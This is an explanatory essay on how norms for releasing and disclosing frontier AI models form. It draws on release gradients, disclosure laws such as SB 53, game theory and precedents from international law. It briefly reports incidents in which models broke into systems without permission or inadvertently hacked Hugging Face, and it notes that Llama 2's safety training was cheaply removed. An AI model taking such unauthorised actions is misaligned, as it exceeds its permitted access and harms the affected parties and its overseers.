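# How norms for releasing and disclosing frontier AI form through early accepted practice

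## Who decides how a frontier model is released and what is disclosed

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write text and software, answer questions, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. The companies that train them, usually called developers or labs, decide how to release each new model, meaning who outside the company may use it and by what route. They also decide what to disclose about the model, its tests, its risks and what has gone wrong with it. Governments have taken part in both decisions mostly since 2025. Before that, developers made them largely alone, and many of the habits they formed are still in use.

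Which models count as frontier models depends on the measure used. SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, uses computing power. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The law places its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) call computing power a coarse proxy for capability because the relationship between the two changes as algorithms become more efficient.

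By late 2026, few companies were at the top of the rankings. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models with 65 points on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI, Google and Meta came next, ahead of the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had 47. Kimi's developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index to measure the gap in time, and found that an Anthropic model had reached Kimi's 3 December score 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag of such open-weight models since January at four months, and Tom's Hardware mentions an estimate of nine months for Chinese models. All these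 figures compare public models, and Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The newsletter Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed-weight models, so each one's choices make up a large share of all cases. Outsiders are poorly placed to make these choices because, before release, only the developer has the model and most of the test results needed to judge its risks. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) found no standards body that could define a responsible release, so developers largely decided for themselves. She doubted that they could judge the wider effects, which takes expertise that a single organisation rarely has. Those effects extend to industries such as cybersecurity, where the labs now help decide which teams get the strongest tools (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*,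 2026).

### From internal use to downloadable weights

Solaiman places release options on a gradient of six levels, from fully closed to fully open. For frontier models, the important differences are between internal use, restricted release, a public interface and downloadable weights.

Internal use is the most closed option. No outsider has access to the model, and at the extreme no outsider knows it exists. The developer keeps full control and may still use the model heavily. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes companies using highly capable models in-house to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a model only once it makes the model available to third parties, and lending it to outside testers does not count.

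In a restricted release, the developer chooses the users and can vet them, monitor what they do and cut them off. According to the product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations may use Anthropic's strongest model in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. The same underlying model is on general sale as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or weaken it in risky areas, so one model can occupy two places on the gradient at once. Solaiman notes that approved users can still give others access by sharing a login or a screen, and that the developer cannot fully monitor this.

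A public interface may be a chat product or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Anyone who accepts the terms can use it, but the model stays on servers that the developer controls. According to Toh and Jain, a host can still monitor usage and limit its rate, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. Determined users sometimes get round the safeguards through the interface alone, but the developer has a chance to notice and respond.

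Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses all of those powers over every downloaded copy. Others can also remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. The UK's AI Security Institute calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" in an analysis covered by The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute also acknowledges that open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it, and rely on a version that no provider can alter or shut down. Developers that publish weights usually still withhold some information. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked included the information about training data that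 the standard definition of open source requires.

Publishing weights is the only release step that a developer cannot undo. It can later restrict access to a hosted model, but it cannot recall files that others have downloaded. Weights can also become public by accident. In 2022, Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion, and the weights leaked 12 days later, before their planned release. Developers use staged release to learn about a model's effects before they take a step they cannot reverse. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) defined it as the gradual release of a family of models over time, with a pause after each stage to evaluate the effects.

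A model's place on the gradient does not reliably indicate how many people will use it. Solaiman (2025) later distinguished availability from practical access in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*. Downloadable weights are little use to someone without the hardware to run them, and a closed model with a simple interface can reach a mass audience, including bad actors.

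### What developers can disclose, and to whom

A company decides what to disclose about a model separately from who can use it. It can sell a model to everyone while explaining almost nothing about it, or describe in detail a model that no one outside the company can use. Disclosure also covers several different kinds of information.

The most familiar disclosures cover a model's capabilities and safety tests. Developers usually publish these in a system card, a report released with the model that also describes its safeguards. They say much less about training data. Training data, computing power and what happens to models in use are among the most opaque subjects in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly scoring of companies' openness. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that drop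 may come from new questions and newly added companies such as Alibaba and xAI. The usual reasons for not disclosing, according to Solaiman, are intellectual property, privacy, competition and the worry that others will misuse the training methods.

Developers can also report what goes wrong, including unauthorized actions by their models and misuse by customers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to three incidents, which the company had reported on 30 July, in which a model broke into a computer system it had no permission to enter. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains case studies of malicious operations that the company disrupted. Anthropic shared some of the intelligence with authorities and industry partners.

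Dangerous findings are harder to handle because the information itself can do damage. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) set out improved attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, neither of which affected a system in use. But in December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, they had told the US government first and gave the public an outline without the methods.

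A developer can disclose information to the public, a government, or a smaller group it trusts. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. The public cannot obtain these summaries or incident reports through a public records request, but from 2027 the office must give the legislature an anonymised summary of incidents each year. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts the public reports with the EU's AI Act, under which similar disclosures go directly to regulators.

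Researchers who want to check a developer's results need more information than the public does. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for them. At the top level, authors publish everything they legally can. At lower levels, they share sensitive material only with vetted researchers, or delay it, in which case they announce immediately that they are withholding something and why. The levels are meant to separate the evidence for a danger from the means of causing it. The December statement comes fairly close to this, although the companies also withheld the exact dates of discovery, and outsiders have no way yet to check the claim.

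### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

- 14 February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, a text generator, and publishes only a much smaller version. The staged release of the four sizes takes nine months.
- 2020: OpenAI offers the successor, GPT-3, through an API and keeps the weights.
- 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework, meaning a standing policy on which capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do about them.
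- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026, as Digital Policy Alert records.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts access to it, an event that Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* covers.
- 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners, Nolan (2026) reports.
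- June 2026: President Trump signs an executive order that lets developers volunteer models for up to 30 days of federal review. The same month his administration bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both, according to Quartz (2026).
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI begins a staggered release of GPT-5.6 Sol, at first only for customers whom the US government has cleared, according to Fortune (2026).
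- July 2026: OpenAI's models inadvertently hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI publishes a report on 26 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes.
- 1 September 2026: OpenAI announces a broad release of its Astra model, with the strongest cyber capabilities initially for trusted testers only, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports.
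- 5 December 2026: Anthropic and OpenAI publish their joint statement on cryptography.

### Two positions on where the norms come from

A norm is a practice that members of a group follow partly because they believe others follow it and expect them to do the same. People who write about AI release disagree, often without saying so, about how a practice becomes a norm.

One view is that norms emerge from early acts. A developer does something in public, and others accept it by copying it, approving of it, relying on it, or staying silent when one would expect them to protest. Critics then judge the next developer against the earlier act. OpenAI hoped for something like this in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of GPT-2. It called the decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and wanted it to serve as a case study. Six months later, OpenAI reported that Hugging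 Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had also held back large models. When California's legislators took up safety frameworks in 2025, they found that the major developers had already made them "an industry best practice".

Others argue that the rules must be specified in advance, and they can use much of the same evidence. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* treats an "emerging norm" of evaluation followed by staggered release as a good start, but says it needs formalising because politicians were bargaining with companies over individual models. California's legislators said they made reporting compulsory because it was uneven. Toh and Jain want an independent body to define who may have which capability, since developers who assign their own tiers do it quickly but without independent verification. The case for advance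 rules is stronger when a step is irreversible. Learning from early acts works when mistakes do little harm, but a developer that publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot withdraw them.

However, people who write rules early have to guess. SB 53 sensibly requires a state department to reconsider the definition of "frontier model" every year from 2027. Lawmakers evidently expected the number in that definition to go out of date.

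The positions are partly compatible, because a legislature can write into law what companies already do. They disagree about whether acceptance is enough to keep a practice going or a written rule is needed. If acceptance is enough, companies would follow a practice before any law required it, even when it became expensive. If a written rule is needed, unwritten practices would weaken once a competitor gained by dropping them.

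Delaying a release is expensive for developers. In The Economist's *Donald Trump’s AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable*, the former AI adviser Dean Ball explains that labs tend to cover the cost of training in the first few months after release, while they still have an edge over competing models. That should make it hard to establish a custom of delaying releases. But restricting access can also earn money. Anthropic's prices for vetted users of Mythos 5.2 start at $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $40 per million output tokens. Axios also describes Anthropic and OpenAI trying to reassure governments about safety while they court investors ahead of stock market listings. When competitors all accept a practice, it may only mean that the practice suits them.

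Setting rules in advance does not solve the problem. Legislators depend on developers for much of what they know about the models, and SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from the documents it requires them to publish. Companies do not always resist rules, since a developer that has to wait would presumably like to know for how long. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI wanted more clarity about approvals for future models after the government asked it to delay the wider release of GPT-5.6.

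## What makes a repeated practice a norm

Several companies doing the same thing is weak evidence of a norm, because each may have its own reason and would continue even if the others stopped. Whether a practice survives once it becomes expensive depends on why companies follow it. Philosophers and lawyers have drawn most of the useful distinctions, usually with examples from outside AI, such as traffic and table manners.

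### Habit, convention and social norm

People follow a habit for reasons that don't depend on what others do. In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the example of wearing winter coats in Pittsburgh. Everyone there expects others to wear a coat, but nobody wears one because of that expectation. Bicchieri would still wear hers if her neighbours went out in shirts.

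A convention depends on other people. David Lewis's 1969 account is still arguably the standard one, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in more than one way. Drivers, for example, have to keep to the same side of the road, but either side will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists his conditions for a convention. Everyone conforms to the practice and expects everyone else to. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and each wants the last person to conform if everyone else does. There must also be a rival practice that they would want the last person to follow if everyone else followed it. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows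 it, and so on. Lewis later allowed for occasional exceptions.

A convention can form without an agreement. David Hume, whose analysis Lewis built on, gave the example of two men rowing a boat who keep time without promising each other anything. An agreement or an order can also change a convention quickly. Bicchieri recounts in *Diagnosing Norms* (2016) how Sweden switched smoothly from driving on the left to driving on the right in September 1967. Once drivers expected the others to switch, nobody wanted to stay on the left.

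Social norms apply where people are tempted to act otherwise. Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow if they believe that most people in their "reference network" follow it and that most of those people think they ought to. The reference network is whoever matters to the choice, which for an AI developer might be other developers, governments or its own researchers. The "ought" has to be stronger than advice. Friends who think someone ought to eat less won't punish him for having dessert, so their opinion doesn't make eating less a social norm.

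These conditions separate a social norm from a moral principle. Someone following a social norm stops when enough others stop. A developer that would withhold a dangerous model even if every rival released one is acting on principle. Its conduct is more dependable than a norm-follower's, but it is poor evidence that a norm exists.

Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, use "norm" and "convention" interchangeably because both kinds of practice get most of their value from wide adoption, though they note that people who break norms risk punishment. The risk of punishment matters for AI releases because a developer may profit from departing from accepted practice.

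### Custom, voluntary commitment and law

Bicchieri uses "custom" for shared habits, such as carrying an umbrella in the rain. International lawyers use the word in a much stronger sense, which is more useful for AI release because it explains how a practice can become a duty before anyone writes it down. According to the International Law Commission, a UN body that works on the development of international law, a custom requires a general practice and acceptance of that practice as law. The practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent, though it need not be old. Acceptance as law means that states follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation. The International Court of Justice distinguished that sense of duty from courtesy, convenience and tradition in a 1969 judgment on the North Sea continental shelf. A state that objects persistently while a custom is forming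 can be exempt from it.

The requirement of acceptance is hard to meet at first, because the first state to do something new can hardly believe that the law already requires it. That belief has to come later, as others start to treat the act as a standard.

Customary international law requires a general practice among states and a belief by those states that the practice is legally required. These two elements apply well enough to frontier developers, even though companies are not states and no court decides what they owe each other by custom. When California's legislators called safety frameworks an industry best practice, they were describing a general practice, which leaves open whether the companies believed they had to have a framework.

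A voluntary commitment is a public promise to do something that no outside rule yet requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one when it appeared in 2023. A company can keep such a promise even if every competitor does the opposite, but it can usually rewrite the promise too. Hume thought the duty to keep a promise rests on a convention, under which people who use certain words accept a penalty if they fail to do what they said. If he was right, the strength of a company's commitment depends largely on how ready its audience is to hold the company to it.

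Laws carry formal sanctions and apply to a company regardless of what its competitors do. Social norms carry informal sanctions, ranging from gossip to ostracism, or none at all. Passing a law does not create a norm. Bicchieri describes cultures where bribing officials is illegal and many people personally condemn it, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated.

### Four tests

These definitions suggest four questions to ask about any practice among developers:

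1. Do most of them follow it?
2. Do they expect each other to follow it?
3. Do those who depart from it give reasons?
4. Does departing from it cost them anything?

How many people count as "most" depends on the group. Bicchieri requires only a "sufficiently large" share of people, and accepts that each person may have a different threshold in mind. In a small group, though, she would expect practically everyone to be prepared to follow its norms. Frontier developers are a small group, so "most" has to mean nearly all of them.

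Expecting something of a competitor has to mean more than predicting it. If a rival never publishes a system card, a developer has grounds for complaint if it thinks the rival owed the public one, but not if it merely predicted that the card would appear.

The question about reasons comes from Bicchieri, who remarks that people who find others' expectations reasonable, and still go against them, feel a need to justify it. Their excuse also reveals what kind of rule they had in mind. Bicchieri points out that "others are unfair too" is the excuse of someone whose fairness always depended on other people's. A developer that defends a thin safety report by pointing to a rival's thinner one has admitted that there was a norm and that it is weakening. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the philosopher Geoffrey Brennan and his colleagues go further and say that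 accountability to each other distinguishes norms from other social practices. But companies employ people to explain things, so a company's explanation is weaker evidence of a norm than an individual's.

In theory, sanctions are the least essential of the four. Bicchieri thinks some people follow norms out of fear and others to please, while others accept the expectation as legitimate and need no sanction. But for companies with competitors and investors, sanctions probably deserve the most weight.

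| Kind of practice | Do most follow it? | Do they expect it of each other? | Do those who depart give reasons? | What does departing cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared habit | Yes | They only predict it | No need | The benefit of the habit |
| Convention | Yes | Yes | Seldom | The failure to match |
| Social norm | Usually | Yes, as something owed | Yes | Often reproach or worse |
| Custom | Yes | Yes, as a duty | Yes | Accusations of a breach |
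| Voluntary commitment | One company is enough | Its audience expects it | Usually | Reputation |
| Law | Not always | Usually | To a regulator or court | A formal penalty |

### A game about report formats

Suppose two developers each publish a safety report with every model, using either format A or format B. Readers can compare the reports only if the formats match, so each developer gets a payoff of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The first number in each cell is the first developer's payoff.

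| | Second uses A | Second uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First uses A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First uses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second developer uses A, the first gets 1 from using A and nothing from using B. If the second uses B, the first does better with B. The same is true for the second developer, so both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone. A developer that did so would lose 1, so nobody has to enforce the convention.

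Real developers will rarely be indifferent about which format they share. Suppose one developer invented format A and another invented format B. Each gets a benefit of 2 if both use its own format, 1 if both use the other's, and 0 if they use different formats. Each would prefer that both adopt its own format, but once both use A, the second developer would drop from 1 to 0 by switching, so it stays with A. The developer whose format catches on first may therefore keep its preferred format in use permanently, which gives developers a commercial reason to publish early.

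Sometimes only one side cares whether their practices match. Bicchieri gives the example of the miniskirt in the 1960s, when most women copied trendsetters who did not care whether anyone copied them. A small developer may likewise copy the format of a large developer's report, and would presumably change its own when the large developer did.

Lewis argued that conventions tend to become norms because each person knows that the others expect and want him to conform, and that they will think badly of him if he acts against their interests as well as his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert replies that rational people could keep to a convention without ever reproaching anyone. Bicchieri offers a plausible explanation, which is that conventions attract reproach when breaking them harms other people. A trader who gives the wrong hand signal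 on a stock exchange floor loses only her own trade, while a reckless driver endangers others. An unusual report format falls somewhere in between, since it makes everyone's reports harder to compare.

### A game about delaying a release

A developer can lose far more by holding back a finished model than by changing the headings in a report. Suppose two developers each have a risky model ready and must decide whether to delay it for more testing without knowing what the other will do. If both delay, each gets 3. If only one releases, it takes the market and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both release, they split the market, share the resulting problems, and get 1 each.

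| | Second delays | Second releases |
|---|---|---|
| **First delays** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First releases** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A developer gets a higher payoff by releasing, whatever its rival does. Releasing gives it 4 instead of 3 if the rival delays, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival releases. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Both developers therefore release and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both delayed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the same numbers that Bicchieri uses. Even if the rival sincerely announced that it would delay, a developer that believed the announcement would still gain 1 by releasing.

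Now suppose customers, staff or officials hold it against a developer if it releases while its rival delays, and this lowers the developer's payoff from 4 to 2. The other payoffs stay the same.

| | Second delays | Second releases |
|---|---|---|
| **First delays** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **First releases** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival delays, a developer now earns 3 by delaying and only 2 by releasing. If its rival releases, it still earns 1 by releasing and 0 by delaying. So "all delay" has become stable, and "all release" is still stable. The payoffs alone do not determine which of them happens. Each developer has to guess what the other will do, and its best guide is what the other did before. Two industries with identical incentives could settle into opposite practices because their first few releases went differently.

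The larger the penalty, the less a developer needs to trust its rival for delay to be the better choice. If the penalty is *p* and the chance that the rival delays is *q*, delaying earns 3*q* on average and releasing earns (4 − *p*)*q* + (1 − *q*), so delaying is better when *q* is greater than 1/*p*. With a penalty of 2, a developer has to think its rival is more likely than not to delay, while with a penalty of 4, a chance above 25% is enough. If the penalty is 1 or less, delay is never the better choice, however much the developer trusts its rival.

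In Bicchieri's slightly different model of the penalty, people who care about a norm lose something whenever anyone breaks it, in proportion to the harm done, whether they are victims or culprits. If the lone delayer also loses 2 from resentment, its payoff drops to −2, and a developer will delay only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will too. Companies that care about fair play might therefore be more reluctant to delay first.

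Lewis's theory does not fit the release game. In a convention as he defines it, if nearly everyone followed the alternative practice, people would want everyone to follow it. But a developer that has decided to release would rather its rival delayed, because its payoff is then 2 instead of 1. The philosopher Seumas Miller found the same problem in the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Someone hunting hares does not mind what the others hunt. Bicchieri's theory fits the release game better, because she holds that social norms turn conflicts of interest into coordination problems.

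The penalty of 2 falls only on a developer that releases while its rival delays. When everyone releases, nobody is penalised, which makes a lapsed norm hard to revive. A law can penalise every release of an untested model. If each developer loses 2 for releasing regardless of what its rival does, the payoff when both release falls to −1, which is worse than the 0 for delaying alone. Delay then becomes the dominant choice, whatever developers did before. This is a good argument for written rules, although it assumes that legislators know which releases to penalise and that someone enforces the penalty. Laws against entrenched practices often fail. Ye and Zino cite footbinding in China, which the Manchu government began trying to abolish in 1665. At the start of the twentieth century, most women in northern rural counties still had bound feet. The practice then disappeared within about 30 years.

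When developers deal with each other repeatedly, breaking a practice can also bring a penalty. If one early release ends the mutual delay for good, the developer responsible gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. The economist Robert Sugden gives the example of two academics who swap houses every summer, each looking after the other's house as long as the other does the same. A developer that expects the next model to decide the whole competition has less reason to consider later rounds.

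Experiments offer some support for the idea that expectations sustain cooperation. Bicchieri reports that when people repeatedly play games like the unpenalised one in a laboratory, they cooperate often at first but much less once some players defect. She thinks they start by assuming a cooperative norm and abandon it when others don't cooperate as expected. Frontier developers may do better than strangers in a laboratory because they are few, know who their rivals are and will deal with each other again when the next model is released. They also have far more money at stake.

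### Five similar reports

Five developers might publish safety reports with similar headings for five different reasons. One could be responding to a large customer's request, while another's lawyers want a record. A third may hope to impress researchers it wants to hire, a fourth may already have to send a regulator something similar, and the fifth may have a founder who believes in openness. Someone who only counted the reports would conclude that all five developers were complying with a norm.

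Bicchieri would ask what each developer would do if most of the others stopped. All five would carry on, so this is a shared habit. Most developers follow the practice, but it fails the other tests. If the large customer lost interest, the first developer could drop its report without owing its competitors an explanation. A lawyer would likewise find no custom here, because the practice is general but the developers feel no obligation to follow it.

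It is hard to find out why a company publishes, because it has good reason to give a flattering answer when asked. Experimenters can avoid relying on such answers by telling one group what earlier participants did, telling another group nothing, and comparing how the two behave, but nobody can run that experiment on five frontier developers. The nearest substitute is to wait until one developer drops the practice and see how the others react. It is therefore hard to tell whether a practice is a norm if no developer has yet had a reason to drop it.

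Shared habits can later become norms. Bicchieri imagines a group whose members happen not to smoke and then come to disapprove of smoking. A member who then smokes faces a social penalty that did not exist before. If readers come to rely on all five reports, they could create the same kind of penalty for leaving one out.

### A rule that everyone endorses and nobody follows

If every developer agreed that nobody should release a model before outsiders have tested it, but all of them released models without such testing, Lewis would see no convention, because he required nearly everyone to conform. Gilbert thought that too strict, because a circle of friends might still have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner even if few of them still did so. International lawyers would agree with Lewis at least that a sincere belief does not make a custom without a general practice.

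Bicchieri takes a middle position. She argues that a social norm can exist without anyone following it, as long as enough people know the rule and would follow it if they had the right expectations about others. She cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving community of hunter-gatherers who tried to avoid owing each other anything. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer to help, and hunted alone so that they would not have to share. They would have had little reason to do this if they did not recognise norms about sharing and returning help. Similarly, a developer that called a new model a minor update to escape a testing rule would be showing that it recognised the rule.

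Endorsement of a practice is weak evidence that it is a norm. Bicchieri notes that what people say they approve of often correlates only weakly with what they do. They may not do what they approve of, or may do what they don't approve of. In a 2006 survey in Burkina Faso, 72.5% of women aged 15 to 49 had undergone genital cutting, while 11.1% supported the practice. The survey covered the women's own attitudes but not what they thought others expected, so it cannot explain why the practice continued.

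The developers in this example may be stuck in the "all release" outcome of the second game, each willing to delay if it expected the rest to. Or they may just be saying what people like to hear. People also misjudge each other. In a survey of Oregon landlords in the early 1970s, all were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Developers could be underestimating each other in the same way, and if so, publishing their real views would help. Bicchieri doubts that this is enough to change a social norm, because people also have to believe that others will act differently. Even if a developer learns that its rivals sincerely want to delay, it still gets 0 if it is the only one that does.

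## How a first act gains acceptance and becomes a precedent

A developer guessing whether its rivals will delay a release can look at what they did last time. But someone has to act first, before anyone has expectations to rely on, and most first acts don't become precedents.

Suppose a developer publishes a list of the safety tests that its new model failed, which no company has done before. The list could become standard practice in five steps:

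1. The developer publishes the list and gives a reason, for example that customers need to know where the model is unreliable.
2. Customers, researchers, rivals and officials react. They may praise the list, attack it or ignore it.
3. A second developer publishes a list of its own.
4. People begin to rely on the lists. A hospital might check them before buying a model.
5. The list becomes the default, and a developer that leaves it out has to explain why.

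The stated reason determines which later cases count as similar. If the reason is that customers need the list, every model on sale should have one, but a model used only inside the company need not. Customers who rely on the lists, such as the hospital, have reason to defend the practice because they would lose something if it stopped. If no one relies on the lists, a rival that copied the practice for its own purposes can drop it just as freely. The process can stall at any step, and the steps can happen in a different order.

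The audience has a central role in practice theory, an approach in international relations. Adler and Pouliot, in *International practices* (2011), define practices as "competent performances". An act is a performance because others can watch it, and it is competent if they recognise it as a proper way of doing that kind of thing. A company can't turn a two-page advertisement into a system card by giving it that title, because readers who know what a system card normally contains won't treat it as one. A first act is harder to judge because it has no standard of its own, so audiences compare it with something familiar.

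Practices and norms can also diverge. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence, in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* (2025), describe four patterns: a practice and a norm may support each other, people may accidentally change a practice by performing it badly, new skills or rules may open a gap between practice and norm, or people may openly contest a practice. Accidental change seems quite likely in an industry that works in a hurry. If a developer publishes a safety report two weeks late because of a rushed launch, and nobody complains, the next developer has less reason to publish on time.

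### When silence counts as acceptance

Audiences often say nothing, and lawyers have had to decide when silence counts as consent, or "acquiescence". The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) sets two conditions. First, the circumstances must have called for a reaction, usually because the practice harms the silent state's interests or rights. Second, the state must have been able to react, meaning it knew of the practice, or must have known because the practice was so public, and had the time and ability to respond. Even then, the state may have another explanation for its silence.

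Much of the apparent acceptance among AI developers fails these conditions. When a company skips a safety report, its competitors lose nothing and may feel freer to skip their own, so their silence is weak evidence that they think the omission proper. The public's silence on the internal use of models is almost worthless as evidence of acceptance, because people can't object to what they don't know about. Small research groups may know about a release but lack the staff to respond, just as small foreign ministries can't protest against everything.

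The commission also rejects the idea of "instant custom", because a general practice takes some time to emerge. A custom can bind a very small group, and the International Court of Justice saw no reason why two states could not have one between themselves. The members of such a group may share an interest or activity instead of a region, which makes small-group custom a closer model for frontier developers than worldwide custom. Small-group custom is also stricter, because every member must have accepted the practice, so if one of five developers refuses, the custom covers at most the other four.

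According to the International Law Commission, a state claiming a persistent objector's exemption from a custom must express its objection clearly, make it known to other states and maintain it. The state needn't respond on every occasion, but staying silent when others would expect it to restate its objection can suggest that it has given up. An objection first made after the rule exists doesn't earn the exemption. If enough states object early, the rule never forms. Some lawyers doubt that the exemption has much practical value. Patrick Dumberry surveyed state practice in 2010 and found no clear case in which it had exempted an objector from a well-established custom.

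A developer that published its weights and said each time that it rejected restricted release would be acting much like a persistent objector. Its conduct would be easier to interpret than that of a company that praised restricted release and then quietly abandoned it. But an exemption does more damage in a market than in diplomacy, because the objector can take customers from everyone who complies. A company can also object while complying, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.6, which makes it harder for others to cite its compliance as consent.

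### Sputnik's overflights in 1957

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. It circled the Earth about every 96 minutes and passed over most of the world's countries without their permission, but no government protested. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each state has complete sovereignty over the airspace above its territory, but no treaty defined where airspace ended.

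The silence meets the legal conditions fairly well. Amateur radio operators could pick up the satellite's signal, so governments knew about it, and they normally guarded their airspace. The Soviet Union itself had protested in early 1956 when American reconnaissance balloons drifted across its territory, and in 1960 it shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

But governments had other reasons to stay quiet. Both superpowers had announced in 1955 that they would launch satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme, so other governments had already heard the reason for the overflights and not disputed it. Nobody could have stopped the satellite. And the United States, the Soviet Union's main rival, welcomed the precedent because it wanted "freedom of space" for its future spy satellites. A policy paper that the National Security Council adopted in 1955 had recommended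 a scientific satellite partly to test that principle. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told President Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally done the Americans a good turn.

The principle soon entered written law. In 1961 the UN General Assembly declared that all states were free to explore and use outer space, and the Outer Space Treaty made this binding in 1967. The Soviet Union argued that spying from orbit was illegal, but dropped this position in 1963, by which time it had spy satellites of its own. In 1976, 19 years after Sputnik, eight equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them, where a satellite stays over one point on the ground. Other states did not accept the claim.

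Sputnik is about the easiest test of the view that norms grow out of early acts. Its overflights placed almost no burden on other countries, and the United States, the most powerful country that could have objected, wanted to fly satellites too. The case therefore gives little reason to expect that practices requiring a company to give something up will become norms in the same way.

### The Truman Proclamation and its imitators

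The United States set a precedent on 28 September 1945, when President Truman claimed control of the natural resources in the seabed of the continental shelf off the American coast. The shelf is the shallow, gently sloping seabed between the shore and the deep ocean. Truman argued that the world needed new sources of oil, that extracting it would take cooperation from the shore, that the shelf was an extension of the land, and that a coastal nation had to watch what happened off its shores for its own protection. His claim did not cover the waters above the shelf, which remained high seas, open to all ships.

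Any country with a coast could use those reasons. Mexico made its own claim a month later, and Saudi Arabia and several Gulf sheikhdoms followed in 1949. Each country had little to lose by copying the claim, since it gained resources in return for recognising that its neighbours had the same right. But in 1951 the arbitrator Lord Asquith, deciding an oil dispute in Abu Dhabi, found that the doctrine was not yet established law. States wrote it into a convention in 1958, and in 1969 the International Court of Justice described the proclamation as the "starting point of the positive law on the subject".

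Other governments used the proclamation to justify wider claims than Truman's. In 1946 Argentina claimed the waters above its shelf as well as the shelf itself. Chile and Peru have very little shelf because the seabed drops steeply off their coasts. In 1947 they cited the earlier claims and declared rights over the sea out to 200 nautical miles. The United States protested in 1948, and for decades afterwards Peru and Ecuador seized American tuna boats. The wider claims partly succeeded in 1982, when the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave coastal states rights over fish and other resources out to 200 miles but preserved freedom of navigation.

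Truman had stated his limit as plainly as his reasons, but others took up the reasons more than the limit. A developer that keeps technical details secret on safety grounds runs a similar risk, because a rival can cite the same grounds to hide an embarrassing test result.

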